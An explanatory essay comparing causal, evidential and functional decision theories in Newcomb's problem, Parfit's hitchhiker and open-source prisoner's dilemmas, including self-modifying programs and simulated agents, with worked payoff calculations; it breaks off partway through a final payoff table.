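# How causal, evidential and functional decision theories fare when other parties can read the agent

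## What are the three theories, and what does it mean to read an agent?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. The rival theories recommend the same act in most everyday choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella. They disagree when another party can foresee the agent's choice and acts on that forecast first. For example, a driver may rescue a stranded traveller only if she expects him to pay her afterwards, or a blackmailer may write only to people who would give in.

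The two long-standing rivals are causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent picks the act with the best expected effects, and evidential decision theory (EDT), under which it picks the act that would be the best news. Functional decision theory (FDT) is newer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed that an agent treat its choice as the output of a mathematical function and pick the output that leads to the best outcome, taking into account everywhere that somebody computes or predicts that function. How well an agent does under each theory depends a good deal on whether it faces a *reader*, a counterparty who can inspect its decision procedure or predict it accurately, and who acts on what they find.

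### One formula, filled in three ways

The theories share more than their quarrels suggest. As Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, sets out the common ground, an agent chooses among acts, the outcome depends on the act and on the state of the world, and the agent ought to take the act with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by the agent's confidence that the act would bring it. Yudkowsky and Soares write it this way:

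EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, U(o) is the value of outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The hooked arrow stands for "if I did a, o would happen". The whole dispute is about how to interpret that arrow, because people can hold different parts of the world fixed when they imagine acting differently.

An agent following EDT reads the arrow as ordinary conditional probability. It supposes that it has just learned of its own act, updates its beliefs as it would on any other evidence, and looks at how good the world then seems:

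EDT: E(U | act = a, observed = x)

Critics object that news about an act is a poor guide to what the act would do. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a woman who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she took the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But had she simply reached for the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. CDT is built to capture the latter thought:

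CDT: E(U | do(act = a), observed = x)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents the world as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent sets the node for that act directly, recomputes everything downstream of it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. This removes from the calculation any correlation between the act and something it does not cause.

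An FDT agent performs the same surgery on a different node. In place of its bodily movement it sets the output of its own decision function, the fixed rule that takes in beliefs and observations and returns an act:

FDT: E(U | do(FDT(x) = a))

The change matters because more than one system may compute the same function. Working calculators in Paris and Tokyo will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two systems *subjunctively depends* on a function when both compute it, and they extend the idea to an agent and an accurate model of that agent. Coincidence does not count. If both calculators happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the one in Paris been green.

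EDT and FDT therefore differ when a correlation does not come from a shared computation. The standard example is a lesion that causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, so an agent who applies the EDT formula directly refrains. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because smoking does not cause cancer and the lesion contains no model of how they reason. This case should carry little weight, because defenders of EDT have a version of the theory that favors smoking, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

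FDT requires an agent to reason from logically impossible premises. If a function returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so by mathematical necessity, yet the agent must ask what would follow if it returned "defect". Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for doing this. They also have none for working out which things in the world depend on a given function, which they consider perhaps the theory's largest open problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the stronger claim that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know. Every figure for an FDT agent therefore assumes that the agent already has the right graph.

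### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, includes a predictor who reads the agent. The agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to one-box, and has otherwise left it empty. She can no longer change the contents.

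An EDT agent conditions on each act in turn. Given that it one-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that it two-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing, but their own probabilities give $990,000.) An agent already certain that it will two-box cannot make this comparison, because it gives one-boxing probability zero and so cannot condition on it.

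An FDT agent calculates the same two numbers differently. It sets the output of its decision function to "one-box", which changes both what its body does and what the predictor's model of it did last week in its graph. The agent believes that the model and the body run the same function, so imagining one of them different means imagining both different. It does not believe that a signal travels back in time.

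For a CDT agent, the choice of one box or two has no causal effect on what is in box B. Let p be the probability that box B is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. If the agent knows that it will two-box and knows how accurate the predictor is, it sets p at 0.01, values two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $10,000, and takes both boxes even though it expects box B to be empty.

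Over many rounds, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. At these stakes, one-boxing has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Philosophers dispute whether this kind of contest is a fair test of a decision theory.

### Acts and policies

A small change to the problem reveals another division, which does not match the one between the three theories. In this version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to one-box *on seeing it full*. Suppose the agent walks in and sees the million.

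CDT and EDT agents now agree. Each takes what it has seen as given, compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and takes both boxes. They seldom see the million, because the predictor expects them to do this, so they average $11,000 again. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even when it sees that box B is full. It evaluates the output that its function gives on the input "full", rather than treating the sight of the money as settling which world it is in. That output helps to determine whether the input ever occurs. If the agent takes the $1,000 whenever box B is empty, one-boxing on "full" is worth $990,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and two-boxing on "full" is worth $11,000.

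An *updateful* agent values each act in light of what it has observed so far. An agent that uses *updateless policy selection* instead chooses a policy, which is a plan that assigns an act to every possible observation. It chooses the policy with the highest expected value before it has observed anything, and then keeps to it. The policy can tell the agent to respond to evidence, but the agent does not revalue the policy once the evidence is in.

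Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory* described an algorithm that receives an input and returns the output with the best consequences, tracing those consequences through every program that runs the algorithm or something logically equivalent to it. The algorithm never explicitly updates its probabilities on the input, and people later called it updateless decision theory, or UDT 1.0. It chooses the output for each input separately, which Dai came to regard as a bug. In a comment under *UDT1.01*, a later retrospective, he quotes his own explanation that he had assumed this would somehow produce the best overall strategy.

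It need not. Put two copies of a program in separate rooms, give one the number 1 and the other the number 2, and ask each for a letter, A or B. Each copy earns $10 if the letters differ and nothing if they match. Under UDT 1.0 the copy holding 1 looks for the best letter to return on 1, but this depends on what the program returns on 2, and the copy holding 2 is stuck in the same way. UDT 1.1, from 2010, removes the difficulty. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally: before looking at its input, the algorithm computes for every mapping f from inputs to outputs

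EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E is a possible history of the world and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm implements f. It picks the best mapping and only then looks up its own input. Both copies find that "A on 1, B on 2" ties with its mirror image, break the tie by the same fixed rule, and return different letters.

Like UDT 1.0, the FDT formula above selects one output for the observation at hand. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that they prefer the version that selects a policy, and that the choice between the two versions matters in certain dilemmas with several agents. MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as policy selection throughout, which lets them arrange the theories in a grid.

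| Theory | How the agent evaluates an option | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and the observation | One box | Both boxes |
| CDT | Intervenes on the act, given the observation | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Updateful FDT | Intervenes on the act in a graph of logical dependence, given the observation | One box | Both boxes |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the policy | One box | One box |
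| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the policy | One box | One box |
| FDT | Intervenes on the policy in a graph of logical dependence | One box | One box |

As the row for updateless CDT shows, an agent with an ordinary view of causation can still one-box in both problems if it evaluates policies, because its policy causally affects the predictor's forecast. FDT differs from plain CDT both in its notion of dependence and in whether it updates, and MacDermott and colleagues attribute the result in the transparent problem to the difference in updating alone. FDT's notion of dependence matters when the agent faces a twin and the agent's policy does not physically cause the twin's.

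### Three ways to read an agent

Newcomb's predictor could forecast the agent's act in several ways. She might go by outward signs. In a version that Barnett quotes, a psychologist has been wrong about one person in two hundred, and he may base his predictions on a gene, a study of the subject's childhood or responses to inkblots. The predictor might instead run a copy of the agent and watch what it does, which fits naturally with Dai's setting, where one program calls another as a subroutine. Or she might inspect the agent's code or reasoning and work out how it would behave. The last two methods are mostly unrealistic for human beings. They are much less so for AI systems because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, other agents can duplicate or inspect source code and model weights.

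These differences matter more to some theories than to others. A CDT agent ignores any reading that is already over. An EDT agent considers only how reliable the reading is, so knowing that a predictor is 99% accurate is enough to determine its choice. An FDT agent also needs to know how the reading was done, because the method can decide its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor builds some representation of the agent's reasoning, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a simulation. A psychologist who looks only at a gene has built no such representation, and by their definition his forecast looks more like the lesion than the calculator.

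If the reader runs a faithful copy of the agent, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the original or the copy. If it is the copy, its act causes the reader's decision, so a CDT agent that cares about the original's winnings has a causal reason to one-box.

Inspecting an agent can reveal more than a single act it will take. It can also show the reader what the agent would do on inputs that never arrive, and why. MacDermott and colleagues argue that, in general, even an accurate prediction of one act must depend on the agent's decision rule, of which the act is only one instance. They consider an agent that one-boxes if and only if the million is *not* there. No predictor can be right about this agent if she fills the box according to the act she foresees and then lets the agent see inside. This is why the predictor in the transparent problem forecasts the agent's response to one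 particular observation.

### Choosing a program and being one

In some situations that theorists study, the reader reads something other than the agent making the decision. The clearest case is a *program game*, in which each player submits a program, each program receives the other's code, and the programs then act. Each player chooses a program before any code has been read, so the other program's response to the submitted code is a causal effect of the player's choice. A CDT player can take this effect into account without any change to the theory.

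Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem submits a program that will choose the boxes for her, and the predictor reads that program. A CDT player calculates that a one-boxing program earns $990,000 on average and a two-boxing program $11,000, so she submits the one-boxing program. If the predictor instead reads the player herself and she then chooses, she takes both boxes and averages $11,000. That is $979,000 less, even though her decision theory and the predictor are the same in both cases.

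The cases differ in whether the agent chooses before or after it is read. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent would eagerly make a binding commitment to one-box if the commitment took effect before the prediction. If it could rewrite itself, it would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind but keep using it for any already under way. While an agent can still edit itself, it is in the position of the player who submits a program.

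The code also has to be open, because the choice of program has no influence on the other side if the other side cannot read it. A commenter on Dai's post imagines two people who each design an AI to play a single prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Neither AI can see the other's code. The commenter reasons that designers who would themselves defect in such a game should build AIs that defect, even if this means writing an exception into an otherwise cooperative algorithm.

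Barnett similarly distinguishes the question of which theory captures ideal rationality from the question of which theory would be best to program into an AI. Only the designer of an AI may fairly dismiss a problem because the system will never meet it. The answers can differ even when everyone agrees about the facts, because a convinced causal decision theorist may have excellent causal reasons to build a machine that does not follow CDT. The success of programs that cooperate in a program game is therefore evidence about which programs are worth submitting, but it does not settle how a CDT agent fares when the other party has already read the agent itself.

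## Who is rescued in Parfit's hitchhiker?

Newcomb's predictor hands out a million dollars for no evident reason. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver who reads the agent has an ordinary motive. She can sell the agent a ride, but she cannot collect her fee until the ride is over.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He asks the only other driver there, a stranger, to take him home, and promises her a large reward that he cannot pay until they arrive. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break the promise. The stranger can tell, so she leaves him in the desert for the night. She would have driven him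 home if he had been disposed to keep promises even when doing so would be worse for him.

Parfit denies that the traveller can simply decide at the roadside to keep his word: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." To make that decision, the traveller must believe that he will sometimes act against his own interest, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true. This assumption rules out a traveller who sincerely but wrongly expects to pay, and who would therefore pass any test of honesty and then keep the money.

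Later versions put the traveller's life at risk and specify the payment. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes a version by Yudkowsky in which the traveller is running out of water, both parties are perfectly selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, an expert at reading facial expressions, who wants $100 from a cash machine in town. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver wants $1,000, being left to die is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. She cannot enforce payment once they arrive.

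### At the cash machine

The agent chooses whether to pay the driver $1,000 after it has reached town. A CDT agent refuses, because nothing it does now can put it back in the desert and it prefers $1,000,000 to $999,000. An EDT agent conditions on everything it has observed, including the fact that it is in town. The probability that the driver rescued it is already 1, so paying would only be evidence that it is $1,000 poorer, and it refuses too.

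Both agents can follow this reasoning while still in the desert, so both expect to refuse to pay. If either tells the driver it will pay, it is lying, and she detects the lie 99 times in 100.

An FDT agent asks what its decision function should return on the input "I am in town and owe the driver $1,000". The agent runs that function at the cash machine, but it also ran it earlier, in the desert, to work out what it would later do. The AI Alignment Forum entry describes this as consulting a model of one's own future decision procedure. The model returns the same output as the function, so the agent could truthfully tell the driver it would pay only if the function returns "pay". The FDT agent pays because it prefers surviving and losing $1,000 to probably dying.

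In this version, the driver only has to judge whether the traveller believes what it says about paying, not model its reasoning. This takes less ability than Newcomb's predictor has, but it reveals what the traveller will do only if the traveller can predict its own behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume that the CDT and EDT agents are smart enough to foresee that they will refuse to pay.

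The updateful version of FDT in MacDermott and colleagues' grid would not pay the driver the $1,000, because once it takes the rescue as given, paying only loses it money.

### The same problem with two transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent version of Newcomb's problem to Drescher (2006) and argue that it is precisely equivalent to the hitchhiker. A rescue takes the place of a full box B, and paying $1,000 in town takes the place of leaving $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The payoffs bear them out:

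| Reader's forecast and agent's act | Hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| She expects the agent to give up $1,000, and it does | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| She expects the agent to give up $1,000, and it does not | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She expects the agent to keep the $1,000 | $0 (left in the desert) | $1,000 (box B empty, agent takes both) |

Every figure in the right-hand column is $1,000 higher than the one to its left. Adding the same amount to every payoff cannot change which policy is best, so an agent that pays the driver because doing so maximises these payoffs should also leave the $1,000 in box A.

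Many people's intuitions do not follow the arithmetic, since they think the traveller should pay but someone facing two full boxes should take both. According to Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, advocates of both CDT and EDT widely accept taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that intuitions differ because the vivid detail in the box story is the abandoned cash, while in the hitchhiker story it is the death, and because refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. A traveller who values honesty for its own sake has a reason to pay whichever decision theory it follows, so comparing the theories requires an agent that cares only about the payoffs in the table.

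Neal also doubts that the transparent problem is entirely coherent, because the prediction now influences the choice. Someone who leaves the $1,000 when the box is full, and takes both boxes when it is empty, makes either prediction come true. Parfit's hitchhiker is odd in a related way, because a driver who abandons an honest traveller never discovers her mistake, as he never reaches the cash machine. Her accuracy about the people she leaves behind therefore depends on what they would have done if she had driven them.

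### How accurate the driver has to be

Let V be the value of the agent's life, c the price of the ride, and a the probability that the driver judges the agent correctly. She rescues an agent that would pay with probability a, and it ends up with V − c. She rescues an agent that would refuse with probability 1 − a, and it ends up with the whole of V. Being left behind counts as zero. So:

Value of paying = a(V − c)

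Value of refusing = (1 − a)V

Paying is better when a(V − c) > (1 − a)V. Collecting the terms in a gives a(2V − c) > V, and therefore

a > V / (2V − c)

With V = $1,000,000 and c = $1,000, the threshold accuracy is 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.03%. At 99% accuracy, paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. If the driver is right only 60% of the time, paying is still worth $599,400, compared with $400,000 for refusing.

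The threshold in the standard Newcomb problem was slightly higher, at 50.05%, because a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 even when box B is empty, whereas the hitchhiker pays only after a rescue.

A single figure for accuracy combines two kinds of error: abandoning travellers who would pay and rescuing those who would not. Suppose the driver rescues would-be payers with probability p and would-be refusers with probability q. Paying is then better when p(V − c) > qV. At these stakes, q need only be less than 99.9% of p, so paying is better even if she is only slightly more likely to rescue payers than refusers. If a suspicious driver rescues only half of the payers and 1% of the refusers, paying has an expected value of $499,500, compared with $10,000 for refusing.

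The more the ride costs, the more accurate the driver must be. If it costs half the value of the agent's life, she must be right more than two-thirds of the time, and as c approaches V, the required accuracy approaches 100%. How much she could charge an agent she knows will pay is a question about exploitation, discussed later.

CDT and EDT agents can accept all of this derivation and still refuse to pay, because the formula gives the expected value of each policy before the driver has judged anyone. An agent already at the cash machine is choosing between $999,000 and $1,000,000, and neither amount depends on *a*.

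### Binding oneself, or becoming someone else

Given advance notice, a CDT or EDT agent would bind itself to pay the driver, just as a CDT agent would bind itself to one-box before Newcomb's predictor examined it. If the driver is 99% accurate, the commitment raises the agent's expected payoff from $10,000 to $989,010, so the agent would spend up to $979,010 to make it.

Precommitment is difficult in practice because the agent must foresee the problem and have some means of binding itself, and Yudkowsky and Soares object to these demands on foresight and resources. A stranded traveller may have no such means. A legally enforceable contract would work, but it would also remove the problem, since the driver could then collect her money from any traveller. A private resolution would not work, for the reason Parfit gave.

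The agent could instead change its own character. Parfit is criticising the self-interest theory, under which each person has one supremely rational aim, that his life go as well as possible for him. Under this theory, it is irrational for the traveller to pay once he is home, but also irrational not to make himself trustworthy beforehand if he can. Parfit concludes that the theory does not condemn itself, because under it the traveller should acquire the disposition that would have got him home. Whether that makes the payment itself rational is a further dispute. Parfit mentions several ways people can change their motives, such as forming habits, changing jobs, reading certain books and having children, but all of these take longer than the traveller has at the roadside.

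A program that can edit its own code could immediately commit itself to paying the driver. A CDT agent would do this only for problems that have not already begun, and whether the hitchhiker's problem has begun depends on when the driver gathers her evidence. If she reads the agent's face after the edit, the edit causes her to believe the agent will pay, so the agent makes the edit.

But suppose the driver copies the agent's code at dawn, the agent can rewrite itself at ten, and the driver decides at noon whether to rescue it. Nothing the agent does at ten affects the copy, so a CDT agent treats its chance of rescue as fixed. If it puts that chance at 1%, becoming a payer is worth 0.01 × $999,000 = $9,990, while remaining a non-payer is worth $10,000. It declines the rewrite to save an expected $10. The driver can predict this from the copy, so she leaves the agent in the desert. She would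 have taken it to town if its original code had been the kind that accepts the rewrite.

Barnett applies the same calculation to an extortion case from Soares and Fallenstein. A researcher who has already copied an AI agent's source code may release a virus that will cost the agent $150 unless it pays him $100. Before he decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it never pays. A CDT agent holds the probability of the attack fixed at some p. Rewriting itself then has an expected value of −$150p and leaving itself alone has an expected value of −$100p, so it leaves itself alone and remains an attractive target.

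Barnett's own proposal keeps CDT's notion of causation but has the agent choose a policy. He locates the policy in the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, which for a program is its original source code. The dawn copy descends from that code, so the policy is an ordinary cause of the driver's verdict, and the agent pays. This requires the agent to see itself as controlling code that somebody else may have written before the agent ever ran. Barnett does not extend this control to the programmer. If the driver judged the agent solely by what she knew of its programmer, the agent's policy would not cause her verdict, and the agent would have no causal reason to pay.

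People can't make commitments before they are born, so any commitment comes too late to affect a predictor that goes by their DNA at birth. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that CDT then recommends two-boxing from every later point in a person's life.

### Applying EDT before the evidence arrives

An EDT agent refuses to pay in town because it has conditioned on being there. Suppose instead that it must decide whether to authorise the payment while blindfolded, without knowing whether it is in the driver's car or still in the desert, and that it pays only if it reaches town. Conditional on authorising the payment, it has a 99% chance of rescue, so it authorises, which is worth $989,010, rather than declines, which is worth $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold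 in the transparent Newcomb problem, and they find it alarming that an agent can expect to be harmed by learning more about its surroundings.

A blindfold does not help a CDT agent, because the driver has already either picked the agent up or left it behind. Authorising the payment costs the agent $1,000 in the first case and gains it nothing in the second.

Updateless EDT produces the same result as the blindfold without requiring one. Before observing anything, the agent conditions on the policy "pay on arrival", finds that it is worth $989,010, and then follows it in town. Following the policy is difficult because someone who applies ordinary EDT at the cash machine will recalculate and keep the money. Updateless EDT therefore needs an agent that does not reconsider the policy after arriving.

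It also needs the policy to be evidence about the driver's verdict, given everything the agent already knows about itself. Neal shows how this can fail with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which an oracle on a game show is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and the oracle asked her about nothing else. Philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so before she chooses, the contestant can infer that her opaque box is empty, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. A driver who judges travellers by their profession would put a philosopher in the same position. If the philosopher knows that this driver always leaves philosophers behind, his willingness to pay is no evidence that she will stop for him, however accurate she is overall.

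When the agent lacks such knowledge, updateless EDT recommends paying some drivers whom the causal remedies would not pay. One example is a driver who decides whom to rescue by checking for a gene, provided that the gene is correlated with paying and remains so given everything else the agent knows. An agent that chooses its policy by its causal effects would refuse to pay her, because its policy can't affect its genes.

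### A traveller who might be the driver's simulation

A CDT agent can have a reason to pay even at the cash machine if it is unsure whether the machine is real. Suppose the driver makes her forecast by running a detailed simulation of the traveller arriving in town. The simulated traveller sees and thinks what the real one would, so an agent at the machine cannot tell which of the two it is.

Cooper and colleagues calculate the strength of this reason in Newcomb's problem, where a simulated agent's choice determines what goes into the real box. If the agent gives equal credence to being simulated and being real, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Neal reaches the same figure and notes that under CDT it does not depend on how accurate the simulation is.

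The calculation for the hitchhiker is almost identical. Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. If the agent is real, paying costs it c. If it is simulated, paying causes the driver to rescue the real traveller, who will then pay and end up with V − c. The expected gain from paying is s(V − c) − (1 − s)c, or sV − c. A CDT agent therefore pays whenever s is greater than c/V, which is one in a thousand at the usual stakes. When s is one half, the expected gain is $499,000.

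Refusing is also unstable. Cooper and colleagues use a rule called Generalised Thirding, under which an agent's credence that it is in a given position equals the share of all expected copies of it that are in that position. Suppose the driver runs one perfect simulation. If the agent is a payer, one simulated and one real copy see the town, so s, its credence that it is simulated, is a half. If it is a refuser, the driver never takes the real copy to town, so only the simulated one sees it. An agent that expects to refuse should therefore be certain that it is simulated, which gives it the strongest possible reason to pay.

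The argument can survive an imperfect predictor. Cooper and colleagues imagine one who is right 75% of the time because she tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails and fills the box at random on heads. Philosophers disagree about what an agent in this position should believe. The two main answers put the probability of being in the simulation at a quarter or a third, and either is more than enough to justify one-boxing.

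Neal's argument also assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, under which a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is itself conscious. Someone who thinks simulations have no experiences can conclude that he is not one. Simulating a human in such detail is also far beyond present technology, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. An AI is easy to duplicate, but Neal is unsure whether the right choice is the same for an AI as for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs are two conscious beings or one.

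The simulation must also care what happens to the real traveller. It will presumably stop existing soon after it chooses, so if it cares only about itself, nothing it does as a simulation matters to it. It should then act as if it were real and refuse to pay. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a being whose thoughts are nearly identical to the traveller's and who is never sure that it is not the traveller. Even so, the rescue depends on what the agent values, and two CDT agents who feel differently about their copies would fare differently with the same driver.

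The most serious limitation is that many drivers don't simulate anyone. Neal recommends taking both boxes when a predictor only sorts people into categories, and he thinks that only a simulation of a person's thoughts could reach an accuracy such as 99.99%. But paying becomes worthwhile once the driver's accuracy reaches 50.03%. If a driver is right 80% of the time because she has good statistics on people like the traveller, a CDT traveller who follows Neal's advice will refuse to pay her, and she will leave him behind four times out of five.

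Cooper and colleagues suggest a way to extend the argument to such cases. If something is certain to act exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy of itself and allow that the agent might *be* the prediction, however the predictor arrived at it. This brings CDT's advice close to FDT's, but for a different reason. An FDT agent supposes that its choice determines both the act and the prediction, whereas this CDT agent thinks it controls only one of them and does not know which.

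Neal considers an agent who can randomise and a predictor who runs three simulations of the agent and goes with the majority. The best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. CDT can endorse small adjustments like this, but the approach requires the reader's response to change smoothly with the agent's probabilities. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems where the response jumps, no reasonable view about which copy one might be will always lead a CDT agent to the best policy.

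Suppose a driver reads the traveller's exact probability of paying from its code and rescues it if and only if that probability is at least 90%. The best policy is to pay exactly 90% of the time, whether the ride costs $10 or $10,000. A CDT agent randomises only when it is indifferent between paying and not paying, and a higher price means it loses more by paying if it is real rather than simulated. If its credence that it is simulated does not vary with the price, it cannot be indifferent at every price, so it cannot always settle on 90%.

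## Who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma between agents who read each other?

When two open-source programs play a prisoner's dilemma, each reads the other, whereas in Parfit's desert only the driver has to read anyone. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds managed by AI systems whose code is public, perhaps because donors insist on it. Each fund has $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it. Each values a dollar spent cleaning up its own town at 3 units and, we can assume, a dollar spent on the other's town at 0.

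If both funds give to the climate, each counts 40,000 units of value. If both give to their own towns, each counts 30,000. If only one gives to the climate, it counts 20,000 and the other counts 50,000. Subtracting 20,000 from every figure and dividing by 10,000 changes none of the choices and leaves the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
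| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the other fund does, defecting is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating.

How the three theories fare depends on what the agent chooses and when. In the *submission game*, a player chooses a program, which the other player's program then reads. In the *simultaneous game*, the other player reads the agent itself, and then both act without seeing each other's choice. In the *second-mover game*, the other player reads the agent and acts first, and the agent sees that act before choosing.

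### Submitting a program

The simplest programs to submit are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It earns 2 against CooperateBot and 1 against DefectBot. Two FairBots cooperate, as explained below, so each earns 2. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot, but only 1 against FairBot or another DefectBot.

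Suppose a player thinks the other has submitted FairBot with probability q, CooperateBot with probability r, and otherwise DefectBot. Then:

Value of submitting FairBot = 2q + 2r + (1 − q − r) = 1 + q + r

Value of submitting DefectBot = q + 3r + (1 − q − r) = 1 + 2r

FairBot is the better of the two whenever q > r, that is, whenever the player is more likely to meet a FairBot than a CooperateBot. A CDT player can calculate this because her submission causes the other program's response. EDT and FDT players get the same figures because their theories also count causal links.

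CDT permits this result but does not guarantee it, and program games can sustain many other outcomes as well. A player who is certain that the other has submitted DefectBot earns 1 with either program, so two CDT players who each expect the other to submit DefectBot may both submit it themselves. EDT and FDT players who know they are copies of each other have an extra reason to avoid DefectBot, because each expects her copy to submit whatever she does, and they earn 2 each if both submit FairBot but only 1 each if both submit DefectBot.

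### Being read and then acting

In the simultaneous game, let u be the probability that the other side cooperates if the agent cooperates, and v the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2u. Defecting is worth 3v + (1 − v), or 1 + 2v. So the agent should cooperate when

u − v > 1/2

The theories interpret the word "if" differently. A CDT agent treats its act as having no effect on the other's simultaneous act, so u equals v and it always defects. An EDT agent treats u and v as conditional probabilities, so the gap between them measures how much evidence its own act would give it about the other's. For an FDT agent, the gap measures how much the other's act depends on the output of the FDT agent's decision function.

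Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how the theories differ with an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who choose in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT twins both defect and get $1,000 each. EDT and FDT twins both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, because each takes the other to be certain to cooperate if she cooperates (u = 1) and certain to defect if she defects (v = 0).

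The same holds against a FairBot that can follow the agent's reasoning. It cooperates if the agent will and defects otherwise, so EDT and FDT agents cooperate and earn 2, while a CDT agent defects and earns 1. CooperateBot cooperates whatever the agent does (u = v = 1), so agents of all three kinds defect and earn 3. DefectBot and CDT agents defect whatever the agent does (u = v = 0), so agents of all three kinds defect against them and earn 1.

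The formula does not determine what happens when an EDT agent meets an FDT agent. If the EDT agent reads the other's code and works out what it will do before choosing, its own act no longer gives it evidence about the other's. It therefore defects, and the FDT agent foresees this and defects too. Suppose instead that the EDT agent chooses while still uncertain about the other's act, and thinks the two acts will very probably match. Both then cooperate if the FDT agent believes that the EDT agent's choice depends on its own. Neither theory has a rule for how much an agent should work out about the other before it decides. The same gap exists when two EDT agents, or two FDT agents, have different code.

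### Seeing the other's act first

In the second-mover game, a CDT or EDT agent that sees the other side cooperate compares 3 with 2 and defects. If it sees defection, it compares 1 with 0 and defects again. An accurate reader foresees this and defects, so the agent earns 1. An EDT agent therefore loses even its twin's cooperation if it gets to see the twin's act first. (This assumes that the agent allows some small chance of a misreading. If it thought the reader infallible, seeing cooperation would make it certain that it was about to cooperate, and it could not condition on defecting.)

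An FDT agent asks what its function should return on the input "the other side cooperated". If the function returns "cooperate", an accurate reader who wants a cooperative partner will cooperate, and the agent earns 2. If it returns "defect", the reader defects and the agent earns 1. So the FDT agent cooperates when it sees cooperation, for the same reason it left $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem, and defects when it sees defection. The updateful version of FDT would defect in both cases, just as it took both transparent boxes.

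A CDT agent that moves first will cooperate with this FDT agent, although it would defect in the simultaneous game. Because its move causes the FDT agent's response, it gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. An EDT agent that moves first also cooperates.

The table below applies these calculations to every pairing and gives the row agent's payoff. The entries hold if both agents read each other accurately, neither randomises, and the CDT agent does not suspect it is a simulation. A question mark means that the theories do not determine whether the row agent gets 1 or 2.

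| Agent | Against CDT | Against EDT | Against FDT | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission game: any theory, having submitted FairBot | ? | ? | ? | 2 | 1 | 2 |
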